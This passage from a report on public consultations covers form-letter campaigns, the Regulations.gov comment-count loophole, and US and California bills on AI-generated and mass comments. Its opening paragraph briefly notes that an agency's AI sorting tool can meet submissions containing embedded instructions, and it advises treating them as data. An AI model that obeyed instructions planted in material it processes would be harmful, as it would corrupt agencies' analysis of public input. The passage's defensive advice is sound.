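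An agency can test its own tool by running it once on all submissions, once with a single copy of each near-identical text, and once with the submissions in a different order. If the main themes change, repetition or order is affecting them. It is safer to draw up the list of arguments from the version without copies, then have ordinary software count the people who made each one. Staff should also check a sample of the model's assignments by hand and make sure that the tool treats any apparent instructions in a submission as text to sort.

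### Reporting people and arguments instead of messages

In 2012 the UK consulted on plain packaging for cigarettes. The government's 2013 summary separated the campaign responses from the 2,444 detailed ones.

| Responses | Number | In favour of plain packaging |
|---|---|---|
| From campaigns | 665,989 | 36% |
| Detailed | 2,444 | 53% |
| All counted together | 668,433 | 36% |

Counting messages would have shown a clear majority against the policy, while counting detailed responses showed a narrow majority for it, with 43% wanting the government to do nothing about packaging. Neither figure measures public opinion, since the campaigns recruited their signatories and the detailed responses came from whoever had the time and interest. Publishing them separately let readers see that the result depended on how people had taken part.

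The net neutrality comments show the same thing on a larger scale. According to PC Gamer's *Almost everyone who sent the FCC a unique comment last year*, the Stanford researcher Ryan Singel found about 800,000 comments that were both real and unique, and 99.7% of them supported net neutrality. By contrast, most of the texts submitted most often opposed it. But Singel's figure leaves out every real person who signed a form letter, on either side, and his method would fail against AI-written comments.

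The proportion of form letters on each side can be informative too. In 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees US federal agencies, proposed new rules for federal grants. Tech Policy Press describes an analysis of roughly the first 51,000 comments that OMB posted, of which 94% opposed the proposal and 6% supported it. Only about one in eight opposing comments came from a form-letter campaign, compared with nearly nine in ten supporting ones. Without the form letters, about 1% of the remaining comments supported the proposal.

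#### How a wrong total reached the press

News outlets reported that the same OMB proposal had drawn 500,000 comments. McKenzie (2026), for example, gave the figure as 496,769. The number came from the "comments received" counter on Regulations.gov, the website where US agencies collect comments. As Marcum and Haddad (2026) explain in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, anyone who attached a file could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the total. One person could therefore inflate the count with a single submission and no AI. When Marcum and Haddad tried this on another proposal, its count went from 310 to over a million by the next day.

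The site's managers removed the question on 4 September 2026 and rewrote the description of the counter six days later, but they left the old totals in place. The OMB proposal is still listed with 496,606 comments received and 164,654 posted. Outsiders who distrusted the total also misjudged it. In July, *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* put the true number close to the roughly 50,000 comments that OMB had posted by then.

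An agency can also have legitimate reasons for posting fewer comments than it receives. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones. It received 121,798 comments on its proposed rule on which waters federal law protects and posted 2,095. Marcum and Haddad think that 47 of these representative letters account for much of the difference. Readers can work out how much of a gap is due to identical letters only if the agency publishes the size of each campaign.

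A report on a consultation could therefore give these figures, in this order:

- the number of submissions received, and the number set aside under each check, with the reason
- the number of different people behind the rest, and how the team tried to verify them
- the size of each campaign, who organised it and who paid, if known
- each distinct argument, with the official response to it
- support and opposition among people who wrote individually and among campaign signatories, shown separately

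The team should also publish what it could not establish. In Southern California's case, the entry under verification would read: 172 people contacted, five replies, three denials, no conclusion about the rest. That would let a board member weigh the emails properly. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, but their effect is hard to isolate because almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue.

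### A US bill on mass and computer-generated comments

The Comment Integrity and Management Act, H.R. 9643, would turn some of these steps into duties for US federal agencies. Its sponsor, the Republican congressman Clay Higgins, says the aim is to deal with repetitive comments from false profiles. As introduced in July 2026, U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) had three main parts:

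- **Human verification.** An agency must check, "to the greatest extent possible", whether a human being submitted each electronic comment.
- **Mass comments.** The agency must label identical or "substantively identical" comments from different signatories. It may post one sample instead of them all, marked with the number it stands for.
- **Policies.** Within a year, each agency must adopt a policy on how it posts and considers mass and computer-generated comments.

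The committee's chair, James Comer, then offered a new version, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026). It keeps the verification and the labels but drops the clause on posting one sample with a count. Agencies could presumably keep posting representative letters as the EPA does, but the bill would no longer require them to print the count on each one. That count was the most useful part of the bill for outsiders trying to judge a consultation.

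#### Who counts as a computer

Under both versions, a comment is computer-generated if its substance is "primarily generated by computer software", including AI, "rather than by a human being". The verification duty concerns who submits a comment, not who wrote it, so a verified person can submit a computer-generated comment and an agent can submit one that a person wrote.

| | A person submits it | An agent submits it |
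|---|---|---|
| A person wrote the substance | Passes both | Fails verification |
| A chatbot wrote the substance | Passes verification, but counts as computer-generated | Fails both |

Someone who gives a chatbot two sentences of opinion, reads the page it returns and sends it in could fall in the bottom left cell, depending on whether "substance" means the opinion or the page of reasons, which the bill leaves open. Someone who writes every word but has an agent file the form because of a disability falls in the top right cell. A person who types in a letter under a neighbour's name passes both tests, since neither depends on which human being is submitting.

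The bill does not direct agencies to reject computer-generated comments, but its closing rule protects only the consideration of mass comments. An agency could adopt a policy of giving computer-generated comments little weight, although its existing duty to consider relevant arguments would still apply. Thousands of differently worded letters from one operator may also fall outside the definition of a mass comment, unless agencies read "substantively identical" broadly enough to include anyone who happens to make the same argument.

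#### Where the bill stands

The House Oversight Committee approved an amended bill, apparently Comer's version, on 22 July 2026. The vote was 24 to 19, with only Republicans in favour and only Democrats against, according to Legis1. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists no later action. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Its 2024 predecessor reached the Senate's calendar that December, according to FastDemocracy's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024), but got no further.

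The groups Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition objected that a similar California measure, Christopher Cabaldon's bill on AI and public comment, put up barriers to participation without doing much about fraud (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1159*, 2026). The same objection applies to the federal bill, whose checks would burden every honest commenter and still miss some stolen names.

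Legislators answered part of the objection by amending the California bill, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), an AI system is not a member of the public, but a person may use one for their own participation as long as the volume and frequency are reasonably consistent with what one person would ordinarily do. This limits how much each person sends, much as a per-person quota does, and leaves people free to choose how they write. The federal definition would treat even a single AI-drafted letter from a resident as computer-generated.

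The California law also lets agencies use the detection tools that AI companies must provide under an earlier state law. According to the committee's analysis, those tools cover audio, images and video, so they would be little help with written messages. The law also forbids using AI to pretend that a person has contacted an agency. If CiviClick's denial is true, that ban would not cover the 20,000 emails that Cabaldon cited in arguing for the bill.
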